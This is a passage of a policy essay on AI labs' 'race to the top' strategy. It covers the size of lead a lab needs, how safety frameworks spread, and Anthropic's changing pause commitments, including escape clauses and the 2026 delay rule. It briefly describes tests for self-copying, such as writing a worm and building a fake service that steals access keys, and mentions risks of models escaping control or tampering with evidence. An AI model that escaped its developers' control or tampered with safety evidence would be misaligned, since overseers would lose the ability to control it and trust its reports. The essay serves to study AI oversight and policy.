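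This is Amodei's own account, and he does not name a practice that spread this way. Zvi, in his response to the essay, calls the dynamic "cool" but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to show they would fit in at Anthropic. Rivals would then get a false idea of what recruits want, although the practice might spread anyway. The pressure also works only between companies that try to hire the same people, so a Chinese developer that rarely loses a recruit to Anthropic has little reason to notice it.

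### How large a lead the strategy needs

A company can follow this strategy in three versions, which need very different leads:

| Version | Purpose | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|
| Being present at the frontier | Safety research on strong models and a voice in policy | None; the company can be a few months behind |
| Being first | A stronger pull on recruits, customers and rivals | Any lead, however short |
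| Being first by enough to slow down | Delaying for safety and still being ahead afterwards | Longer than the delay |

Staying at the frontier is expensive, even for a company that doesn't lead. In 2024, Amodei predicted that training a frontier model would cost about $1 billion that year, and Perrigo noted that the trend pointed to about $10 billion for the next generation. A company that only wants to do research on strong models must still raise these sums from investors or customers, and because most of them want the best model available, it is pushed towards trying to be first.

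Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Perrigo that the company's essential bet was that safer technology makes more money. If he is right, rivals will copy safe practices for profit, and no developer needs a lead to persuade them. But the profit motive would not make them copy a delay that loses sales.

A careful company that joins the race also leaves less time for any other leader that might have wanted to slow down. In the earlier example of developers scattered at random over six months, adding a third developer shortens the leader's average lead from two months to six weeks. Amodei judges the strategy by whether the overall risk is lower than if Anthropic did not exist, and this lost time counts against the strategy in that comparison.

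Amodei says the leading company has more influence because it can push others harder to improve. He also admits that being ahead accelerates the field. If influence had closely followed the rankings in late 2026, companies would have gained and lost it within weeks. A company's reputation among recruits probably lasts longer.

Only the third version needs a margin, and the median lead of three months allows a delay of less than three months.

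### What has spread

The best-documented case of a practice spreading is the safety framework, a document in which a developer sets out how it will test for severe risks and what safeguards it will use. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. They also describe the frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

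Anthropic was not the leader when it published its policy. GPT-4 had been in first place since March 2023 and stayed there for about five months afterward. OpenAI published its own framework in December 2023, while it was still ahead. This is good evidence for Amodei's claim that a company can influence others without being in the lead, and it makes the case for being first harder to prove.

The law now mostly requires developers to have a framework. Anthropic says that governments have begun to require frontier developers to write and publish one. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, thinks no government has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under certain conditions. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he explains that policymakers care a great deal about which measures are feasible without unduly slowing the industry, and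 that they find it much easier to require something developers already do.

A frontier company can influence whether its rivals adopt safety measures that barely slow development. If Anthropic screens requests for help with biological weapons and still sells a leading model, a rival can't easily argue that such screening is impractical. Setting an example works badly for persuading rivals to delay, because a delay does slow a company down.

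A legal duty can also come to differ from the voluntary practice behind it. To comply with California's law, Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework in addition to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Zvi takes this as a sign that a company will, if necessary, give regulators one document and follow another in practice.

### Copying or common pressure

Anthropic was the first company to adopt a responsible scaling policy, but the others did not necessarily copy it. In 2023, before he joined Anthropic, Karnofsky worked with METR to develop and pitch the idea of such policies. Some companies may have got the idea from him and METR, and Anthropic may just have been the quickest to act.

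Governments then asked for frameworks directly. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Google DeepMind had published its framework only days before the summit. METR counts twelve companies with published policies, which matches Williams and Freund's figure once Anthropic is included.

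If companies were copying Anthropic, we would expect them to have adopted some of its particular choices, including ones no government had asked for. If they were responding to common pressure, we would expect them to have acted at around the same time and done roughly what the pressure required. There is evidence of both. Williams and Freund say that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Anthropic also reports that some have built classifiers similar to its own to guard against biological weapons. These filters check what users ask and what the model answers. A promise to publish a framework does not require this safeguard, so its adoption is better evidence of copying than the number of frameworks.

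Some companies have not published a safety framework despite Anthropic's example and their own public promise to do so. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these frameworks, lists six companies that made the Seoul commitment but have not published one. Three are Chinese: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, made some of the strongest Chinese models of 2026.

A more recent example shows more clearly who followed whom. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic made a specific and unusual promise to take in embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI then made the same commitment, and Amodei says a White House accord advocated similar steps for the industry.

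But the practice has been weaker than promised. Zvi reports that the companies are letting evaluators in without giving them an employee's full access, partly to protect their intellectual property. Rivals may therefore copy the announcement more readily than they grant full access.

### How weaker commitments spread

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Williams and Freund fear that other companies will use this as an excuse to weaken their own promises, without adding the public risk reports and safety goals that Anthropic introduced at the same time. If other companies adopted safety frameworks because Anthropic had one, they may also follow its example in weakening them.

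Karnofsky does not believe that any frontier company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because its policy called for it, so he sees little loss in companies admitting this and hopes they will. He would rather see them publish risk reports that outsiders can compare, since a good report from Anthropic would put pressure on the others to improve theirs. He says the strength of that pressure depends on how worried people are about AI.

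Weaker promises have an advantage over stronger ones. A company needs pressure from recruits or regulators to adopt an expensive safeguard, but it saves money by dropping one. In 2024, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, told Perrigo that voluntary commitments like Anthropic's could easily give way to the profit motive.

Anthropic did add a commitment to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is more effective and the cost is comparable. Williams and Freund welcome this as supporting a race to the top and encourage other companies to make the same commitment. If they did, any developer could raise the standard for all of them, even if it wasn't in the lead.

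### The Claude that Anthropic held back

Anthropic's first major act of restraint was to hold back the first version of Claude, before the company had a public product. Anthropic says it trained the model in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. Perrigo says training ended that summer, when the company had about 50 employees. Amodei decided against a release because he feared it would start a race. The race began anyway some three months later, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

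Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. On a podcast that NDTV reported on in February 2026, Amodei said that "probably the world gained a few months" and that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI.

ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so the time gained was about three months if Claude was ready in late summer, or perhaps seven if it was ready in spring. Both figures assume that a chatbot from a little-known start-up would have caused as much excitement as ChatGPT did. Amodei later argued that the models of 2023 were too weak to learn much from, and that argument applies to 2022 as well.

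Perrigo reports that many people concerned with AI safety saw the decision as a sign that Anthropic put safety ahead of money and fame. That reputation could attract the recruits that the race to the top depends on. But the decision could not have persuaded OpenAI to wait in 2022 if OpenAI did not know that Anthropic was waiting.

In 2024, Amodei was less sure about the decision than his later remarks suggest. He told Perrigo he suspected it had been right but that it was "not totally clear-cut". He compared it to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by betraying the other, although both would do better if they cooperated.

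### The dispute over advancing the frontier

Some people understood Anthropic to have promised restraint in later releases as well. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Amodei gave Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, the impression that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". After talking with Amodei in October 2022, the writer Gwern similarly understood that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only second-best ones.

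A policy of releasing only models no stronger than the best public ones would have suited a company that wanted only to be present at the frontier. It could have studied the strongest models without giving rivals a new public target. Anthropic's first two Claude models were consistent with this policy, since both were weaker than GPT-4.

The release of Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 did not fit it. Anthropic announced that the Claude 3 family "sets new industry benchmarks", and Perrigo wrote that Opus was, by some measures, the most capable model publicly available. A commenter on *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a post defending the release, contrasted the announcement with what Moskovitz had understood and accused Anthropic's staff of lying about the company's plans.

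Others disputed that Anthropic had broken a promise. A second commenter on the same post mostly accepted that senior staff had privately given people this impression, but did not think the company had violated its commitments on releasing models. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* also says there was never a hard public commitment, but criticises Anthropic for not clarifying its position.

It is also arguable whether Claude 3 Opus "meaningfully" advanced the frontier, since the model it overtook was already a year old. That argument is weaker for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which no other company matched on Epoch's index for nearly three months. By 2026, Anthropic was setting records on the index, and Amodei was openly arguing that its strategy works better from first place. Whatever he told investors in 2022, Anthropic no longer holds back from releasing the best model.

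bhauth (2024), in *Anthropic AI made the right call*, argued that the release of Claude 3 Opus was good for safety. If OpenAI alone had the best version of a world-changing technology, it could charge high prices, which would make AI companies more attractive to investors. A strong competitor weakens that pricing power. This would slow the race if expected profits are what drives it. But a competitor also shortens the leader's lead, and in the race model a shorter lead makes the leader less careful.

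Zvi objects to the strategy as a whole. He thinks Anthropic is racing to superintelligence while also racing to the top, and so encourages others to do both. He considers even Anthropic's safety standard badly inadequate, and thinks spreading it does too little good to justify the extra speed. He also argues that if, as Amodei concedes, the race to the top works from second place or joint first, Anthropic could have most of the influence without pushing the frontier forward.

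Amodei replies that Anthropic has handled the tension imperfectly but that its record supports the strategy. The events of 2022 back him up on one point, since Anthropic's restraint did not stop a rival from starting the race. But they don't count against Zvi's suggestion, because a company can stay close to the leader without trying to pass it. Choosing between the two views requires knowing how much influence Anthropic gains by being first. The spread of safety frameworks suggests that it had considerable influence without being first.

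### Speeding up now to slow down later

If the strategy requires a lead, a developer may also have to rush to build the lead that would later let it slow down. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, can be read as a plan of this kind. OpenAI wanted to release a series of increasingly powerful systems so that people and institutions could adapt gradually. It said it might later become important to get independent review before training a new system, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power.

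In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), the blogger Scott Alexander objected that gradual adaptation does not require OpenAI to move at full speed. He argued that a company serious about gradual adaptation would release one system, wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned what they could, and only then release the next. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February 2023, and was planning to announce GPT-4 within months.

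Alexander then reconstructed better arguments that OpenAI might have had in mind, though he had not asked the company. One is that developers should save their lead until AI is close to dangerous levels, an argument that Clymer and the alignment roadmap later made too. In Alexander's example, careful developers have a two-year lead and can use it to study either weak chatbots now or more dangerous systems later.

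Another argument is that if developers find the easy software improvements early, later progress will depend on buying more chips, which is slow and hard to hide. AI would then take longer to go from slightly smarter than people to vastly smarter. Alexander also considered whether going faster now might lengthen the time between the first frightening incident and the most dangerous systems, giving governments more time to respond.

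He doubted all three arguments. OpenAI's language models had given it a lead of only a few months over Google, Facebook and Anthropic, and small companies had soon matched its image generator. He thought this work had moved everyone forward together. The alignment researchers he knew already had enough to study in existing models. The plan also relied on companies using their lead, when the time came, for safety instead of profitable products.

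A simple calculation shows how much depends on the length of the lead. Suppose that hurrying brings dangerous AI forward by C years but gives a careful developer a lead of L years when it arrives. Let v be the number of years of present-day research that one year of research at that point is worth, and let p be the chance that the developer both keeps its lead and uses it for safety. Hurrying gains more research than it loses if

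p × v × L > C.

Alexander noted that forecasters on Metaculus had moved their estimate for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, although he thought they had overreacted. If hurrying had caused that whole shift, C would be 12. With a two-year lead and research going ten times as fast, hurrying would still be worthwhile if p were above 60%. With a three-month lead, it would be worthwhile only if it brought dangerous AI forward by less than two and a half years, even if the developer were certain to use the lead well. At p = 50%, the limit falls to 15 months.

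Soon after Alexander wrote, GPT-4 gave OpenAI a longer lead than his examples suggested. But that lead was gone by early 2024, before AI could do the safety research that would have made a late pause so valuable.

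## Promises to pause at danger thresholds, 2023 to 2025

A company that plans to use its lead to slow down later has to recognise when to do so, and by then customers and investors will be waiting for its next model. Anthropic tried to settle the question in advance in September 2023, when it promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards were inadequate for its models' capabilities.

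In a pause commitment of this kind, the developer names a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability such as being able to help an amateur make a biological weapon. It chooses tests that show whether a model is near that threshold and lists the safeguards such a model would need. It then promises to halt if a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready. METR found that conditions for halting were a common element of companies' safety frameworks.

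A pause commitment applies to a company in fifth place as much as to the leader, so it doesn't formally require a lead. But a company without a lead falls behind as soon as it pauses.

### One threshold, from test to halt

Anthropic modelled its scheme on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. It put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), meaning that the model showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to pose a significant risk. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

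To test for self-copying, Anthropic drew up five sample tasks that would each take a human expert about two to eight hours. In one, the model had to write a worm (a program that spreads from machine to machine) and release it on a small test network. In another, it had to imitate Anthropic's service with a working fake that secretly collected customers' access keys. The model had ten tries at each task and passed if it succeeded once. It reached the trigger if it passed at least half the tasks, meaning three of the five.

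Anthropic deliberately set this threshold low. A model that succeeds on one try in ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries. Anthropic also reasoned that someone could probably make such a model succeed much more often with little effort.

Anthropic planned to run its tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is the computing power the same model would have taken without improvements in training methods. It aimed to set the trigger a factor of six below the level it considered dangerous. A model that fell just short of the trigger in one round of tests could be almost four times past it by the next, which would still leave a factor of 1.5 before the danger level.

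Anthropic later estimated that the effective compute of frontier models grew about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. At that rate, sixfold growth takes six months and 1.5-fold growth takes about six weeks. Anthropic would therefore have to halt between six weeks and six months before its model became as dangerous as it feared. This makes the halt safer but puts Anthropic at a greater disadvantage, because a rival without such a buffer could keep working during that time. The median lead between companies since 2024 has been only three months.

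When a model reached the trigger, Anthropic could continue training if the ASL-3 security measures were already in place. Otherwise it had to stop and check whether the test had been too strict. If so, it would write new tests and update the policy before resuming. If the model really was close to the threshold, training would stay on hold until criminals were unlikely to be able to steal the model and states could do so only at significant expense. Anthropic also had to define the warning signs for ASL-4 before continuing. If the model had already passed the threshold, the company would lock access to its weights and consider deleting them.

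In addition to security measures, releasing an ASL-3 model required that leading experts spend dozens of hours on each dangerous subject trying, without success, to get seriously harmful help from the model.

Anthropic set no time limit on a pause. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford one, and to keep its existing models available to customers in the meantime.

### How competition entered the policies

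In its 2023 policy, Anthropic said it would judge the danger of its models by comparing them with a world without other advanced AI, because taking competitors' models into account could lead to a "race to the bottom". If other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, Anthropic wrote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

Anthropic's policy allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency. If, for example, a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions substantially. An ordinary competitor with poor safeguards would not have counted as such an emergency.

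Version 2.0, in October 2024, made it easier for Anthropic to relax its safeguards. It added an escape clause that let the company do so if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. The rival did not have to be a rogue state, and the clause could apply when the rival was only about to pass a threshold, provided its actions posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic put the clause in a footnote and did not mention it in the list of notable changes at the end of the document.

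Anthropic's tests for dangerous weapons still used a fixed baseline, which was what an attacker could do with the online resources of 2023. A careless rival would therefore change only what Anthropic had to do about the danger from its own model, not its judgement of how dangerous that model was.

OpenAI followed in April 2025, when it announced its new framework and wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this statement.

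OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each type of risk, High and Critical. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches the High threshold. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what those safeguards should be.

Even outside the escape clause, OpenAI's internal safety group considers the risk that other companies' models already create, among other factors, when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI attached none of the clause's conditions to this routine judgement.

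Google DeepMind moved in the same direction. In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, it wrote that if a model reached the warning level before safeguards were ready, the company would put deployment or development on hold or add other protocols, such as more precise tests. That version made no exception for competitors. The September 2025 version no longer includes the sentence about a hold, and safeguards on other companies' models are now one factor in deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

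| Policy | What sets it off | What the company may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | "a clearly bad actor (such as a rogue state)" is about to cause a global catastrophe | "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" | Consult governments and make the case publicly as far as possible |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes or is about to pass a threshold "without implementing measures equivalent to the Required Safeguards" | "lower the Required Safeguards" | Acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to regulate |
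| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical system "without instituting comparable safeguards" | "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" | Confirm the facts, acknowledge the change, add no meaningful risk and stay "more protective than the other AI developer" |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Other public models are "similarly capable and have few mitigations" | Treat the risk added by its own release as probably low | The usual internal review |

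OpenAI's clause is the strictest of the later three because it requires OpenAI to remain safer than the rival it is responding to. Anthropic set no such minimum in 2024, but promised to press for regulation. Google DeepMind didn't write an exception. It made comparison with rivals' safeguards part of its normal procedure, so it doesn't have to announce when a rival's weak safeguards have affected a decision.

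### The case for an escape clause

Suppose developer A is three months ahead of its rival, B. A's model reaches a danger threshold and needs safeguards that will take six months to build. Three months later, B releases a model with the same dangerous ability and no safeguards, so anyone who wants to misuse that ability can go to B. If A waits the remaining three months, it protects few people, loses customers and lets the less careful company set the industry's pace.

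Anthropic reasoned in 2024 that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. This holds better for some dangers than for others. Suppose B's unprotected model creates a 2% chance of a catastrophe in a year. If the danger comes from terrorists who could get the same help from either model, A's release adds little to the 2%. But if the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control, A's unprotected model could escape too, and the total rises to almost 4% if the two risks are equal and independent.

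Google DeepMind's framework partly reflects this difference. The company considers rivals' safeguards when it decides whether to release a model that people could misuse, but doesn't list them as a factor for models that could greatly accelerate AI research. When it decides how to protect either kind of model from theft, it considers rivals' practices. Anthropic's and OpenAI's clauses apply to every type of risk for which the companies set thresholds, although OpenAI's condition about overall risk could exclude the cases where a second model matters most.

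Some safeguards also do little good unless every developer adopts them. Google DeepMind recommends its highest level of security for a model that could replace any of its AI research teams, but stresses that the whole field must adopt it. A thief who can steal an equally good model from a company with weak security gets the same ability, however well other companies protect their models.

A company that halts alone also gives up more progress as AI speeds up research. OpenAI considers self-improvement Critical if, for example, AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. A company that halted for one month at that point would give up five months of progress at the 2024 rate.

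An escape clause can also make a promise more honest, because a company that would resume anyway once a rival overtook it admits this beforehand. The clause's conditions oblige the company to tell the public when it happens.

But against a careless rival, the clause limits the pause to roughly the length of the company's lead, even though the promise never mentioned a lead. In the example, A promised six months of safety work but may resume after three, when B reaches the threshold. Under Anthropic's wording, A could resume slightly earlier, once B was clearly about to reach it.

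### How two escape clauses unravel

The main objection is that a rival can have an escape clause too. Suppose A and B are now level, their models both need six months of work on safeguards, and each company has a clause like Anthropic's. Both companies do the full six months' work as long as each sees the other doing it.

Now B decides that four months of work is enough. A concludes that B's safeguards are not equivalent, which leaves A free to lower its own, and it settles on three months. Because A's safeguards are now weaker than B's, B's clause allows B to go down to two. The companies can continue like this until neither takes any precautions, even though each would have completed the work if the other had.

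OpenAI's minimum is meant to keep companies from repeatedly cutting their safeguards in response to each other. If company B cuts its safeguards to four months of work, company A may cut its own only to slightly more than four. B's safeguards are still weaker than A's, so B's own clause gives it no reason to cut further. The decline stops after each company has skipped about two months of work.

This only works if the companies judge each other accurately. They may not, because much of what protects a model is secret. Anthropic, for instance, gave only a general description of its planned security measures so as not to help attackers. If each company thinks its rival's safeguards are one month weaker than they are, and keeps its own half a month above that estimate, the decline starts without anyone cutting corners first:

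| Move | Company | What it believes its rival has | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Both | | 6 months |
| 1 | A | 5 months | 5.5 months |
| 2 | B | 4.5 months | 5 months |
| 3 | A | 4 months | 4.5 months |
| 4 | B | 3.5 months | 4 months |

After 12 moves, no safeguards are left, although each company believes throughout that it is the more careful one. OpenAI's requirement to confirm the facts rigorously would stop this decline at the first move if the companies could inspect each other's safeguards or both trusted an outside inspector.

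A first defection becomes more likely as the number of developers grows. If twelve companies all had escape clauses, and each had an independent 10% chance of cutting its safeguards in a given year, there would be a 72% chance that at least one did. The others could then consider following it, whereas unconditional promises would still bind them. A developer that never made a promise can also trigger the clauses, since none requires the careless rival to have a policy of its own.

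No promise to pause in this period was unconditional, because the companies wrote the rules themselves and could revise them. Even a company whose policy had no escape clause could, under pressure, change a threshold, a test or a list of safeguards.

### The rules in use

After 13 months, Anthropic turned the self-copying threshold into a checkpoint in version 2.0. Reaching it would lead to more testing and faster preparation but would not automatically require ASL-3 safeguards. The company had concluded that a model with these abilities, at the level it first had in mind, didn't need those safeguards. This may have been a sound technical judgement, but the change removed one of the two original reasons for a halt, and did so before any model had reached the threshold.

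Anthropic also gave up the sixfold buffer. In a review of its first year under the policy, it admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and that existing methods could not predict one with confidence. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. The company judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

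Version 2.0 also made a full halt less likely by allowing Anthropic to use interim measures if the ASL-3 safeguards were not ready. These measures had to give the same level of assurance, and could include blocking certain answers or switching to a weaker model for certain subjects. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need to withdraw a model or delete its weights. It still promised to pause training of equally capable or stronger models until the security standard was in place.

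The first major test came on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. Anthropic had not established that the model had passed the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. Under version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a model counted as having passed a threshold unless Anthropic could show that the model was far enough below it.

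Anthropic had described its planned safeguards seven months earlier. They included real-time filters, slower checks afterwards, and a procedure for responding quickly when someone finds a way around the protections. The policy had given the company a reason to prepare, so it could release the model with safeguards instead of holding it back. This is good evidence that a threshold can get a company to build safeguards, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic would have halted for months if the safeguards had not been ready.

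Eight days before the release, Anthropic had also made its security standard easier to meet. Version 2.0 had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state from the list of thieves that the standard had to stop. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor. Anthropic lists no change to the escape clause in that version or in version 2.1, which had added a second weapons threshold and split the AI research threshold in two.

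It is harder to establish whether any developer halted under its own threshold rule before 2026. Anthropic's public log of its policy contains no such halt. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had no models at the Critical level, the only level at which its framework called for a halt to development. But a company could wait a few weeks for safeguards without announcing it, and outsiders would see only a slightly later release.

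By the end of 2025, Anthropic was finding it harder to tell whether its models had crossed the threshold for AI research. It reported for Claude Opus 4.5, and again for Opus 4.6, that ruling this out increasingly depended on judgements more subjective than it would like. On 10 February 2026, it concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy with version 3.0, in which it promised to delay only if it had a significant lead.

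## Anthropic's 2026 rule: delay only with a significant lead

In version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic separated the safeguards it would adopt whatever its rivals did from the stronger ones it recommended to the whole industry. It replaced its promise to halt until it had the stronger safeguards with a promise to delay in two situations that depend on its competitors, which it described in a short appendix.

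### What Appendix A requires

Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) first covers the situation in which Anthropic is in the lead. In this situation, Anthropic has built, or is about to build, what it calls a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic will then delay development and release until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

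Anthropic's recommendations for the industry indicate how much that argument would have to cover. For a model that greatly speeds up AI research, a developer should show that nobody, including attackers backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. It should show the same for its own employees, up to the chief executive. It should also show that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself, allowing for the possibility that AI systems have tampered with the evidence.

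Anthropic also promises to delay if its competitors are careful. This promise applies when other companies have highly capable models, or soon will, and Anthropic has strong evidence that all of them can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk. Anthropic will then delay until, as far as it can tell, it can reduce risk at least as much as they do.

In the appendix, Anthropic also promises to try to match a competitor's better safeguard when the cost is comparable, but it does not promise to delay in order to do so.

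Anthropic's duty to delay ends once its lead is no longer significant, so it would not have to use up the whole lead. If it is five months ahead and considers anything under two months insignificant, it would have to delay for at most three months, assuming its rivals keep up their usual speed. With a lead of three months, the median between companies since 2024, the maximum delay would be one month.

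### Terms without numbers

A model is "highly capable" if it could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. For now Anthropic tests this only for AI research, by asking whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

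In April 2026, Anthropic explained that this means doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not researchers' productivity. Doubling the rate of progress is usually harder, because faster researchers still have to wait for training runs. The duty to delay therefore starts later than it would if Anthropic measured productivity.

Anthropic doesn't say how long a lead must be to count as significant, what counts as "clear evidence", or how near "soon" is. Suppose it estimates that its closest rival is six months behind, but the evidence is consistent with anything from two months to ten. If "soon" means within one month, Anthropic can rule out a rival model in that time and has to delay. If it means within four months, Anthropic can't rule one out and may carry on.

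Doubt about the lead can end a delay as well as prevent one. Anthropic's duty to delay starts only when it has clear evidence of a significant lead, but the duty ends if the company merely stops believing that the lead is significant.

### Eight situations

The table shows what the two promises to delay require when Anthropic has a highly capable model but no strong safety argument yet. "Ahead" means that no rival will soon have such a model, and "level" means that at least one rival has such a model or soon will. A careful rival is one that can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk.

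| Anthropic's position | Rivals | If Anthropic knows their state | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | All careful | Delay until it has a strong safety argument or no significant lead | No duty to delay |
| Ahead | At least one careless | Delay until it has a strong safety argument or no significant lead | No duty to delay |
| Level | All careful | Delay until it reduces risk as much as they do | No duty to delay |
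| Level | At least one careless | No duty to delay | No duty to delay |

When Anthropic is ahead, its duty to delay doesn't depend on how careful its rivals are, because none of them will soon have a comparable model. When it is level with them, it has to delay only if every relevant rival is careful and it has strong evidence of this. One careless rival is therefore enough to remove the duty, and so is a secretive one, even if it is careful in private.

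A company that wants Anthropic to match its precautions therefore has to make them visible. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expects that if Anthropic found strong evidence that its models would not cause a catastrophe, it would likewise publish what it could and offer to share the rest privately. He thinks promises like these could help prevent a race to the bottom if every company did the same. But he doesn't expect the appendix to do much good or harm as it stands, and describes it as a signal of Anthropic's intentions, not a solution to the coordination problem.

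Karnofsky is wary of any stronger promise that depends on what rivals do, because Anthropic can rarely find out. If it had promised to pause whenever it lacked evidence about them, it might have to pause at great cost even when nobody thought that wise.

That choice reverses what happens when Anthropic doesn't know where its rivals stand. The previous version required it to halt unless it found that a rival was going ahead without equivalent safeguards, so it had to halt even if it knew nothing about its rivals. Since February 2026, it no longer has to halt in that case. Williams and Freund call this a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if its competitors had weaker ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones if its competitors do, or if it has a clear lead.

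Some press reports made the rule sound stricter than it is. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. The rule also lets Anthropic go ahead before any competitor has released such a model, if it cannot rule out that a rival will soon have one and cannot show that the rival is careful.

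Even when Anthropic has no duty to delay, it may have to explain its decision to go ahead. It promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. If it finds that the industry's models pose a high risk and goes ahead partly because rivals pose much of that risk anyway, the report must compare its models and safeguards with theirs. The report must also describe the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee it, must both approve such a report.

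### Near-parity in 2026

By November 2026, Anthropic may have met the first condition for a delay, which was being about to build a highly capable model. On 10 November, it told investors that it had reached its threshold for AI research "based on what we expect from future models". In a document from the day before, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

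Anthropic would have found it harder to show that no competitor would soon have such a model, because OpenAI had just matched Anthropic's best released model on Epoch AI's index within days.

There was also no public evidence that every rival near the threshold could make a strong safety argument. Companies had begun letting in outside evaluators, who might eventually provide such evidence, but the evaluators did not yet have full access.

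Conditions in November 2026 looked most like near-parity with at least one careless or secretive rival, and Appendix A requires no delay in that case. Anthropic still postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. Unless it had private evidence of a significant lead, it did more than its rule required.

The rule probably did not apply in the spring either. Amodei says Anthropic had a lead of several months then and was holding back an earlier version of Mythos, but if Mythos 5.2 fell short of the threshold in November, the earlier version presumably did too. Anthropic therefore seems to have come close to having a model that the rule covers only when its lead was no longer clear.

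### Why Anthropic changed its promise

Anthropic's official reason for the rule was a collective action problem. It feared that if one company paused alone, the least careful companies would set the pace. It said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put more weight on present competition. Zvi quotes him in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* as saying that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Kaplan did not consider the change a U-turn.

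Karnofsky gave a different kind of reason. He said the old promise distorted Anthropic's judgement of its own models. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to pause alone, which would greatly harm the company and bring the public little visible benefit. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

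The November announcement partly supports his argument. Anthropic declared that it had reached the threshold for AI research when doing so apparently triggered no duty to delay. The policy instead calls for steps such as ambitious security research, close monitoring of AI development inside the company and outside review of its Risk Reports. But the old pressure would return if Anthropic had a long lead, because it could then avoid a delay by concluding that its model was not quite highly capable or that its lead was not quite significant.

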